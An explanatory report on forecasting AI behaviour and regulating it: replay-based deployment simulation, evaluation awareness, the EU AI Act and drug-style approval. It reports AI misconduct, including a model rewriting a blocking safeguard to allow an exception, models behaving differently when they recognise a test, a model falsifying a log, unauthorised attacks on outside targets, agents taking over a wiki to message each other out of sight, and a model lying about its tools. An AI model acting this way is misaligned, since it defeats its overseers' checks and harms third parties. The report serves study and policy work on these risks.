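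The method reduces the need to imagine how people will use a model, but someone still has to decide what counts as a fault. Replaying old conversations with the GPT-4o update would probably have produced plenty of flattery, but this would have helped only if OpenAI had told a grader or an auditor to treat it as a fault.

### Simulating an agent's tools

A chatbot only writes replies, but an agent also runs programs, edits files and sends requests over the internet. Testing an unreleased agent on real systems could therefore cause the damage the test was meant to predict, as OpenAI's hacking tests did at Hugging Face.

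OpenAI therefore has a second language model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used GPT-5.4 for programming, and had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn of each. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and a read-only connection to network services. To check realism, the researchers showed a real session and a simulated one to another model, acting as judge, and asked which was real. When the simulating model had none of these resources, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When it had all of them, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

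The simulation suggested that GPT-5.5 would misbehave slightly more often than GPT-5.4, mostly in minor ways, such as changing code when the user had only asked a question. Serious misconduct appeared in about 0.01% of sessions for both models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, describes a larger difference. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' programming tasks with Astra and with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's, a gap too wide to plausibly be chance. In one of the 34, the user had asked Astra to deploy emergency changes directly from unreviewed code. A safeguard blocked this, so Astra rewrote the safeguard to allow an exception.

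OpenAI treats this as evidence about risk inside the company more than about risk to customers, because its employees use the model differently from customers. A difference between the mix of situations in a test and the mix in real use is called distribution shift. Replaying engineers' tasks can accurately predict how a model will behave with engineers without predicting how it will behave with a teenager or a small business.

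### Models that recognise a test

Conventional tests often look like tests, for example because they contain exam-style questions or ask for a file with a name typical of programming exercises. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness by showing it complete conversations and asking whether each came from real use or from a test. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of those from conventional tests, depending on the group of tests. The real conversations it mislabelled mostly involved people who were trying the model out or wanted help with schoolwork.

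This matters for any regulator who wants to sort models before release. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *m* in real use, recognises a share *a* of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will then measure a rate of

(1 − *a*)*m*.

They underestimate the problem by a twentieth if *a* is 5%, but if *a* is 99% they see only a hundredth of it and may class a dangerous model as safe. They can also overestimate the problem, because a model may behave worse in a test if it reasons that nothing there is real.

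The 99% case is extreme. A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. In 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in OpenAI's tests for misconduct, depending on the group of tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations. Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does.

Training can strengthen the habit, however. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of training meant only to improve the model's abilities. OpenAI later trained the model to behave well. In one test, which gave o3 a reason to falsify a log, misconduct then fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest or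 to stop writing down its thoughts about who was watching.

Even in a replay, newer models' reasoning sometimes shows awareness of being tested. This happened in 9.6% of the replayed programming tasks for Astra and 2.8% for Sol, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI dropped every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness stated in the reasoning therefore does not explain why Astra did better, though unstated awareness might. OpenAI also found that Astra could do more without written reasoning than earlier models and had more control over what its reasoning revealed. Both abilities also weaken the simulation, because many of its graders rely on that reasoning.

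Anthropic has examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, the model it restricted in April, for signs that the model recognised it was being tested without saying so. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that work, such signs appeared in about 29% of the test scenarios. When Anthropic suppressed these internal signals, the model cooperated more with misuse, but its tendency to deceive or seek power changed little.

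Outside testers had similar trouble with Astra. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found stated awareness of being tested in 41% of its runs at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo had only three days to test the model and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence that Astra was or wasn't aligned.

A model that behaves well in one test may behave badly in another. In a hacking exercise, OpenAI planted a tempting target outside the assigned task, and Astra never attacked it. Britain's AI Security Institute then built an exercise in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules prohibited using it. All the targets were simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility, so the institute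 could not say whether Astra would attack a real target.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

The best forecasts depend on records of private conversations that only the developer has. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a public substitute, a collection of conversations called WildChat. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish their conversations.

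OpenAI's researchers replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with its newer models. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in about 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This is better than one might expect from a collection that was two to three years old. An outside group could use WildChat to get a rough idea of which faults are common in a new chatbot.

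WildChat is much less useful for predicting how agents behave. For six kinds of misconduct closely connected with agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two messages from the user, so the sample includes few long exchanges of the kind described in the lawsuits over ChatGPT. People who know that strangers will read their messages are probably also less inclined to confide in a chatbot. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either, but this mattered less. Without it, the average error factor for misconduct rose only from 3.6 to 4.0.

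A public collection makes it possible to compare models from different companies, which cannot share their users' conversations with one another. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers. Eleven of those models had also appeared in an earlier comparison made with an Anthropic testing tool, and the two rankings of them almost matched. The researchers acknowledge that the judge, an OpenAI model, may have been biased towards other OpenAI models.

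A regulator could check private conversations without reading them by giving the developer graders to run on a random sample and receiving only the totals. It would still need some way to confirm that the sample was random. A rule that required forecasts based on past conversations would favour established companies, because a new firm has none to replay.

### Small steps and new kinds of system

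OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Behaviour just below that rate could still occur almost 500 times a day if a system sent 100 million replies daily. Researchers could include more of the riskiest conversations and correct their estimates for this, but they would need some idea of which conversations were risky.

People also change their habits when a new model can do new things, and a larger sample of old conversations does not solve that problem. Suppose a replay forecasts 10 bad replies per 100,000. The new model has a feature that its predecessor lacked, which accounts for 2% of its use and goes wrong 1% of the time. If everything else happens as forecast, the real rate is

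0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 29.8 per 100,000,

or three times the forecast. Replaying ten times as many old conversations would only make the wrong figure more precise.

Such shifts seem to have been modest between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released about three months apart in the same product. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. It relies on records of how people used an older model instead of observing how they use the new one, so it works best when people will do much the same things with both. Microsoft would not have learned from its records of ordinary web searches how a chatbot behaves after two hours of conversation about its feelings.

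Defenders of learning from use can fairly point out that each of these forecasts depends on earlier use. Millions of people had to talk to GPT-5.2 before OpenAI could simulate GPT-5.4. Deployment Simulation offers very little for the first system of a new kind, because that system has no predecessor.

But the first records don't have to come from the whole public. If 10,000 volunteers each had ten conversations with a new kind of system, the developer would have 100,000 conversations, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that occurs in three of every 100,000. The developer could replay those conversations with each revised version, forecast what a larger group would experience, then give that group access and check the forecast. If the forecast failed, the developer would have good reason not to expand further until it understood why.

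## The EU AI Act: sorting AI systems by risk in advance

Legislators have to write rules for AI systems that nobody has built yet, whereas a company can forecast how its next chatbot will behave from records of the last one. The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, is the largest attempt so far to sort AI systems by risk in advance, which Howell and others think is impossible. Legislators have already had to fix the Act twice, once in draft and once after it became law.

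### The classes

The Act sorts most AI systems by their use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have separate rules. The dates below reflect *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026.

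| Class | Example | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring | Nobody may sell or use the system | February 2, 2025 (a ninth ban from December 2, 2026) |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | Credit scoring, exam marking | Checks before sale and monitoring afterwards | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk parts of products under Annex I | AI in robot-assisted surgery | The same, as part of the product's usual safety checks | August 2, 2028 |
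| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 |
| General-purpose models | The models behind ChatGPT | Documentation, and more for models with "systemic risk" | August 2, 2025 (fines from August 2, 2026) |

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect the EU as a whole, if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters exceeds that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

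A developer can calculate this number before anyone has tested the model, which suits a rule that has to work in advance. But it measures the computing used to train a model rather than the danger the model poses. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, after three years a developer could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computing. The Commission can change the threshold and can also designate individual models below it.

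The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. But the Act's risk classes don't specify how probable any harm is. Credit scoring is on the list because a mistake can deprive somebody of a loan, not because anyone measured how often such mistakes happen. Legislators can draw up such a list without knowing every harm, but it puts excellent and terrible credit-scoring systems in the same class, so somebody still has to tell them apart.

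### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Its place in the Act depends on a series of questions.

1. Does it do anything prohibited? Ranking applicants is legal. A version that judged candidates' emotions from video of their faces would probably be illegal, because the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces.
2. Is its use on the high-risk list? Annex III covers recruitment, and the Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example.
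3. Does an exception apply? A system that only does a narrow preparatory task, such as putting CVs into a common format, can escape the high-risk class. A system that profiles people cannot, and ranking candidates by their personal data is profiling.
4. What must the company do before selling it? It has to manage the risks, examine its training data for bias, keep technical records and make it possible for a person to oversee the system. It then assesses its own compliance, since recruitment software doesn't need approval from an outside body.
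5. What must it do afterwards? It has to monitor the software in use and report serious incidents.

Discrimination in hiring is an old problem, and the company could test for this important fault without putting the tool into public use. Suppose the tool shortlists 20% of men and 16% of women. The company would need to run it on about 1,450 old applications from each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. It could also submit each application twice, changing only the name, to check that the gap doesn't come from differences in qualifications.

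Putting the system into use would also show, for example, whether recruiters follow its ranking blindly or whether applicants learn to tailor their applications to it. A limited trial with a few employers could probably show both.

The classification gets harder if an employer pastes job applications into an ordinary chatbot. The Act relies on a system's "intended purpose", which is the use the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, and a chatbot company need not mention recruitment. An employer who turns the chatbot into a ranking tool takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot company must help the employer with information and technical access unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer could then be responsible for a model it knows almost nothing about.

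### ChatGPT and the missing class

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no class for AI systems without a particular purpose. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) describes how legislators tried to add one. The Council, which represents the member states, proposed rules for "general purpose AI" that might be put to high-risk uses. Providers would have been exempt if they excluded such uses in good faith in their instructions. The European Parliament proposed separate duties for "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. The final Act has a chapter on general-purpose models.

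Kretschmer and colleagues attribute both proposals to the "ChatGPT frenzy". That explanation fits the Parliament's proposal better than the Council's, because the Council's drafts had included rules on general-purpose systems since November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's launch. So some officials had already noticed the gap by thinking about the technology. ChatGPT's popularity then made the gap politically urgent and showed how many people would use such a system.

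The episode is evidence against sorting AI systems by intended use alone, because no list of uses can classify a system whose users decide what it is for. It is weaker evidence against advance rules in general. The EU published the amended law about 20 months after ChatGPT's launch, and no part of it applied until February 2025, so no company had to undo anything.

*“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) describes how China issued rules on "deep synthesis", including labels for synthetic content, on November 25, 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared. New rules on generative AI took effect the following August. The duty to label synthetic content still had a purpose when more people started producing it, and China added the missing rules in less than nine months, though Neuillé treats the first set as obsolete almost at once.

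The second correction to the European law came after people had been hurt. The 2021 proposal banned four practices and the 2024 Act banned eight. The Omnibus added a ninth ban, on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. In the amendment, the European Union gives the "widespread use" of such systems as a reason for acting. The harm was already known, since apps that undress women in photographs had existed since at least 2019, but legislators had underrated it, much as OpenAI underrated medical spam.

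The new ban also differs from most of the Act in that it applies to what a system will actually do, whatever its instructions say. It covers systems made to produce such images and any other system on the market that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. Providers must correct misuse that they observe or that others report. A regulator can send a system a few hundred test requests to check what it will produce.

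### How the Act allows for learning

Several provisions allow for gaps in lists drawn up in advance. The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, considering factors such as any harm already reported and how easily people can reverse it. But the uses must fall within eight areas already listed, such as education, employment and policing. Chatbots that people confide in fall outside all eight. Unless such a chatbot breaks the bans on manipulation or on exploiting vulnerable people, the company mainly has to tell users that they are talking to a machine and meet the duties for the underlying model. Software that ranks job applicants is therefore in a higher risk class than the kind of chatbot in the lawsuits over suicides.

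The Act allows a form of controlled deployment called testing in real-world conditions. A company can try a high-risk system on real people before selling it if it files a plan that limits where, on whom and for how long the system is tested. A test can normally last up to six months and be extended once by the same length. Participants generally have to give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. For example, an employer could let a tool rank applicants while recruiters who hadn't seen the ranking made the real choice. California doesn't require reversibility for driverless cars, where it would be impossible. The Omnibus extended such tests from Annex III uses to AI in regulated products, including products such as vehicles and aircraft if a member state allows it.

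A company can also join a regulatory sandbox, where it develops and tests a system under a plan agreed with the authorities. Every member state must have at least one, but the Omnibus delayed the deadline by a year, to August 2, 2027. No one seems to have published a count of the AI sandboxes already operating or a collected account of the lessons learned from them. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) notes that the authorities must report lessons from the sandboxes and, where relevant, recommend changes to the Act, but that much of this framework is "designed but not yet operational".

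Governments remain enthusiastic about sandboxes. On September 9 the Commission made a non-binding proposal to coordinate sandboxes for all kinds of products, which Divissenko, in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026), sees as a quiet way to simplify regulation from the bottom up. On December 4 the member states agreed on common principles, according to *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026). But AI sandboxes are voluntary, so the firms with the most to hide can stay out. Regulators will probably learn most about small, cooperative companies, which get priority in the new sandbox that the Commission's AI Office may open.

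Finally, post-market monitoring requires providers of high-risk systems to record and review what happens when their systems are used. It has produced little so far, because no system officially counts as high-risk until December 2027. The Omnibus also replaced the Commission's power to impose a common template for monitoring plans with a duty to publish guidance and a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. This gives companies flexibility, but nobody can tell which of ten recruitment products is the worst if their makers all define and count errors differently.

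### The first incident reports

Learning from use has begun for general-purpose models. Most large developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission treats as a practical way to comply with the Act. After release, signatories have to keep monitoring their most powerful models, give outside evaluators access to them and update their risk assessments. They must report a cybersecurity breach within five days, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen.

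The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes the first serious-incident report since the Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. In the spring, OpenAI agents had taken over an abandoned German-language wiki and used it for two months to exchange messages in roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5, though its leaders had known for weeks. The Commission would not disclose when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met its duty to report "without undue delay".

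The case exposed three weaknesses. First, nothing was stolen and nobody has shown any measurable harm, so neither of the two deadlines clearly applied. Yet regulators need reports of harmless misbehaviour so that they can act before somebody gets hurt. Second, the rules rely on the company to notice an incident, but outside researchers discovered this one. Third, the Act's duties for a model begin when its developer puts it on the market, but the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never released.

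This last gap arises because the Act excludes research and testing done before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The hacking exercises that reached real companies are hard to classify as either excluded testing or real-world testing.

Officials are now finding out how far the law reaches. The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on July 31, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By October it was investigating both companies, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the open question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

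The Commission can demand technical records, examine models, question staff and order changes, and it has opened confidential channels for reporting violations, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

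### What the postponement taught

The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply in August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them by 16 months, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, mainly because preparations were late rather than because of how AI systems behaved. Companies were supposed to follow technical standards that translate the law's general duties into specific tests and procedures. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. Many member states had also been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

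Ball's complaint that governments threaten developers before anyone has defined a properly functioning system is partly justified here. But engineers and statisticians can write a standard for recruitment software in committee, without the software first rejecting millions of applicants. The delay came from poor preparation, and more public use would not have shortened it.

The Parliament presented the changes as a way to help companies while keeping the law's main provisions and its risk-based approach. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) faults the changes for keeping them. She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels gave itself more time without fixing that. Critics who think the Act is too weak can also object to the 16-month delay. The high-risk duties would have produced monitoring data and incident reports, so postponing them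 also postponed the evidence that could show which side is right.

Some products will be exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This spares companies from rebuilding old products, but it also gives them a reason to avoid major improvements. In practice, the exemption may not last long for online software, because it changes so often.

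### Whether risk classes are the right object

Kretschmer and colleagues argue that the Act works backwards, from a vast range of possible harms to their causes. They want regulators to focus on inputs, especially data, and to make companies liable when a system breaks the law. A firm would then need to know what went into its system and how to retrain it. They also doubt some of the Act's safeguards. A person checking a sample of an AI system's decisions will often miss rare errors, and may react too slowly to stop the ones they notice. The original proposal required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which no real dataset is. Legislators later changed this to require it only as far as possible.

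Their remedy would work poorly for the ranking tool. Rejected applicants seldom know that software ranked them, let alone why, so they can hardly sue. Someone would have to inspect the tool or compare its results across thousands of people, which is the purpose of the Act's duties. Liability is more promising where the injury and its cause are obvious, as in a car crash.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) identifies a difficulty that would remain under either approach. Engineers wrote most AI risk management standards for narrow systems. Assessors normally start from a system's intended use, but for a frontier model they also have to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and most organisations don't list possible misuses systematically. This is a good reason to expect advance classification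 to work better for recruitment software than for the model underneath it, and Howell could fairly cite it in her favour.

### Rules that change with the evidence

In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review in February 2026, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich draw a different lesson from the Act's revisions. They argue that changing a rule once people understand a technology better is a strength. They reject Collingridge's dilemma, the choice between acting now on poor information and waiting until it is too late, because governments can regulate more than once. They also point out that waiting is a decision, since it shapes how society comes to use the technology.

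They propose that agencies gather evidence at every stage of regulation, adjust their rules accordingly and improve their own methods of learning. They warn that in the early days of steam trains, officials worried about passengers suffocating at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected exploding boilers. The story supports humility, but boilers had already exploded in factories and on steamboats, so officials could have learned about the danger from existing records without waiting for the trains.

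Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser admit that their proposal is hard to carry out, because political agreement is difficult to reach and institutions prefer stability. They also report that observers saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the decision to revise the Act. A government that weakens a rule under political pressure can claim that it learned from experience. Outsiders can't check that claim without seeing what evidence prompted the change, and the short article doesn't explain how an agency would be made to show it.

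Adaptive rules also create uncertainty for the people they affect. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog argues that the Act's provisions for constant experiment make it less stable than it appears, and asks who bears the uncertainty. The Omnibus suggests that both companies and applicants do. A company that spent heavily to be ready for August 2026 gained little over a rival that did nothing, so both may be less willing to prepare early for the next deadline. An applicant whom a biased tool rejects in early 2027 can still use ordinary discrimination law, but lacks the safeguards that the 2024 Act was due to provide by then.

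Legislators could reduce this uncertainty by stating in advance what evidence will change a rule and how, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's adjustable speed limit. The Commission proposed something similar in the Omnibus. The Annex III duties would have started six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or in December 2027 at the latest. The Parliament and the Council replaced this with a fixed date, so companies now know when the duties begin but not whether the standards will be ready by then.

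## Approval before release: the drug model and the American bills

The EU lets most makers of high-risk AI systems assess their own products before selling them. A company must get a regulator's approval before selling a new medicine. In the United States, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). People who want governments to license AI often cite drug approval as a model. Drug regulators also learn from use, but that use starts with a few dozen volunteers, and the company needs permission before it sells to the public.

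### How a medicine gets approved

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the stages of drug approval, and the FDA's public guide to drug development gives typical numbers of participants.

1. The company tests the compound in the laboratory and on animals.
2. In phase 1, between 20 and 100 people take it, most of them healthy, while researchers look for toxic effects and a safe dose.
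3. In phase 2, up to several hundred people with the disease take it.
4. In phase 3, researchers give it to between 300 and 3,000 patients and usually compare them with others who get a placebo or an existing treatment.
5. The FDA examines the results and decides whether the company may sell the drug.
6. After approval, the FDA collects reports of side effects and can order further trials, add warnings or take the drug off the market.

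The three phases of trials are a form of controlled deployment. If a drug poisons volunteers in phase 1, the company can stop before hundreds of patients take it.

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold the mixture without testing it for toxicity. It killed more than 100 people. In response, Congress passed a law in 1938 that required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A simple animal test would have revealed the harm before the company sold the mixture.

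Drug trials, like tests of chatbots, can miss rare events. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular reaction, researchers can be 95% confident only that the reaction affects fewer than about one person in 1,000. A reaction that affects one in 10,000 has about a 26% chance of appearing in such a trial, but it would harm about 100 people if a million took the drug.

### What regulators learn after approval

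In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (2017), Downing, Shah and colleagues followed 222 new drugs for a median of almost 12 years. They counted three kinds of safety event: an FDA safety communication, an added boxed warning (the FDA's most serious kind) and a withdrawal for safety reasons. Seventy-one of the drugs (32%) had at least one such event, and the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

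So even a demanding approval system misses a good deal, as Howell would expect. But only three of the 222 drugs left the market for safety reasons. For the rest, doctors learned more about who should avoid the drug or what to watch for. Judged by withdrawals, the FDA was right to allow the sale of almost 99% of these drugs, although regulators may be slow to withdraw a medicine that patients depend on.

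One of the three was efalizumab, a psoriasis treatment that the FDA approved in 2003. By early 2009 three patients had confirmed cases of a rare and often fatal brain infection, and all of them had taken the drug continuously for more than three years. The maker withdrew it that spring. The trials before approval were too short to show this harm, however many patients took part. Short trials would also miss the harm from a chatbot that damaged people only after months of conversation.

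Safety events were more common among drugs that the FDA approved through a faster route or close to its deadline for a decision. This suggests that more evidence and time would have exposed some risks earlier, though drugs approved through the faster route treat serious diseases and may be riskier anyway.

The 4.2-year delay is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the system for AI. A molecule stays the same for decades, so a warning found in the fifth year still helps the next patient. An AI company that released a new model every three months would have released about 17 more models before the typical first warning arrived.

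Regulators already approve one kind of AI, the software in medical devices such as programs that read X-rays. Most of these devices reach the American market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which often requires no trial on patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices whose makers had reported no clinical testing had more recalls on average. A recall may mean only a software correction, so the 6% figure does not measure how many devices were dangerous. Still, a trial with a few hospitals could often catch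 faults that appear so soon, and many of these devices never had one.

### No drug firm could do this

In *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi imagines a drug company that announces "gradual iterative deployment" of a medicine with known safety problems. He writes that nobody would accept this and that OpenAI should not get away with it either. He wants technology companies to bear the burden of proof and to test their products on informed volunteers first.

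This is a good argument against skipping the trials, but Mizrahi doesn't claim that laboratory work is enough. He proposes controlled deployment with consent, which the moderate version of the case for learning from use also recommends. Some AI companies have already done part of this, as Anthropic did with Mythos and Microsoft with Bing's chatbot, but they lack an outsider who sees the results and can refuse the next stage.

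Carpenter and Ezell regard the combination of required tests and a veto as the core of the FDA's power. They define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must run tests before it may take a further step, such as selling the product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. A regulator has trouble getting the tests it wants if it has no veto, and a veto would be arbitrary without tests.

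Approval also changes what firms do before they apply. The regulator usually demands more evidence than a firm would gather on its own, so the firm tests more. The firm also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because most of its future profit depends on products that still need approval. Both incentives would probably be strong for AI companies, which earn much of their money from recent models. OpenAI might have looked into its testers' comments on the flattering version of GPT-4o if it had expected an outsider to read them.

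### Where AI differs from medicine

Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless think that simply copying the FDA would work poorly for frontier AI. Drug approval works because several conditions hold, and AI meets only some of them.

A drug regulator approves a definite product, a particular molecule. An AI company can sell one underlying model as two products, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, and the safeguards around a model can greatly change how it behaves. Licensing the bare model would therefore require different tests from licensing the finished product.

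Drug regulators know where to look for most of the harms a drug could cause. They have standard methods for measuring liver damage, for example, because so many drugs strain the liver. AI testers have reasonable measures of a system's hacking ability, but they began to measure users' emotional reliance only recently, and nobody has a standard measure of AI's effect on society.

**Tests that the regulator can see.** The FDA learns of trial results at about the same time as the company, and hospitals and professional bodies also know that the trial is under way. By contrast, OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs about two months before the public learned of the company's part in the Hugging Face break-in.

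Doctors, pharmacies and insurers make it difficult to sell an unapproved medicine widely. AI developers can reach customers without going through comparable intermediaries, although the largest training runs need data centres that are hard to conceal.

Approval before release is more practical when regulators have a manageable number of firms to oversee. Frontier AI meets this condition well, since only a few companies can build the most capable models. Approval is less practical for everyone who downloads an open model and modifies it.

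Another difference is that a drug's side effects mostly affect only the patient who took it, while an AI agent can harm companies that never agreed to use it. The consent of volunteers therefore doesn't cover everyone at risk.

Carpenter and Ezell expect regulators to overcome some of these difficulties by experimenting with rules and improving tests. An earlier draft, Carpenter's *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), adds that rules for AI may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, and that regulators will learn by doing. This partly answers Dickinson and Frazier, who fear that early statutes will become entrenched. The EU's experience only partly supports this answer, because legislators revised the AI Act within two years, but mostly by postponing it.

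### Must a test rest on a theory?

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) object that testing a language model is unlike crash-testing a car. They argue that a test predicts safety only if a causal theory links test results to what happens in use. If a dose is safe for patients of a certain weight, for example, pharmacology gives a reason to expect it to be safe for other patients of that weight. Deep learning, the technique behind chatbots, has no such theory, because nobody can say which features of a question a model is responding to.

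They imagine a regulator testing a talking toy for children. Every dangerous request in the test happens to contain the word "help", and none of the safe ones does. The toy could pass by refusing every request that contains the word, then give bomb-making instructions to a child who leaves it out. Mathematical proof is not an easy alternative, since even proving that a model always begins a sentence with a capital letter can require an impractical amount of computation.

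Testers can learn more without a theory than the objection implies. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, when nobody knew how it worked. A randomised trial can show that a drug helps, because chance decides which patients get it and the groups should otherwise be much alike. A random sample of what children say to toys would include some dangerous requests without the word "help", and would probably expose the trick. OpenAI had no theory of why GPT-5.4 lied about its tools, but by replaying old conversations it predicted that the lying would happen three times as often.

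Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that drugs sometimes have unexplained side effects and that regulation doesn't need a perfect theory. Their argument is stronger when the tested sample no longer resembles actual use. People's requests to chatbots change within months, while human bodies change little from year to year. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, a problem that doesn't arise when a trial measures a drug's effect on the liver. These are good reasons not to rely on a single test before release, and to repeat the test as use changes.

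For high-risk uses, they would require a person to approve the model's decisions. For other uses, companies would have to define how the product can fail and warn users that such failures cannot be fully prevented. With human approval, nobody needs to predict the model's behaviour, because someone examines each result. This could work for a hospital's diagnoses or a bank's loans. It would be impractical for a chatbot that sends millions of messages a day, and it could miss the harm done by an agent that takes thousands of steps that each look harmless.

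### Certification without a ban

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), by the American lawyer Matthew Scherer, proposes a middle course between requiring a licence and having no control at all. Congress would create an agency to certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but they would face strict liability, which means paying for the harm a system caused even if they had been careful. Victims of a certified system would have to prove negligence. The agency would also write rules for testing before certification. These would let researchers try out a system in restricted settings without facing strict liability, and applicants would submit the results.

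The evidence in this scheme comes first from tests and then from lawsuits. A company that is sure its product is safe can skip the certificate and risk its own money, so a regulator's mistake does less damage than it would if the regulator could forbid the product. But, as Ball concedes about liability in general, a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than its assets. Certification also makes it harder for victims to win damages. If an agency had certified GPT-4o without testing for flattery, the families now suing OpenAI would have had to show that the company was negligent, though they might have been able to cite its testers' unease.

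### What the White House asks of companies

American companies do not currently need federal approval to release a model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up federal agency reviews of new frontier models, but ArcaMax describes the reviews as voluntary. On September 29 he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord. It is formally called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

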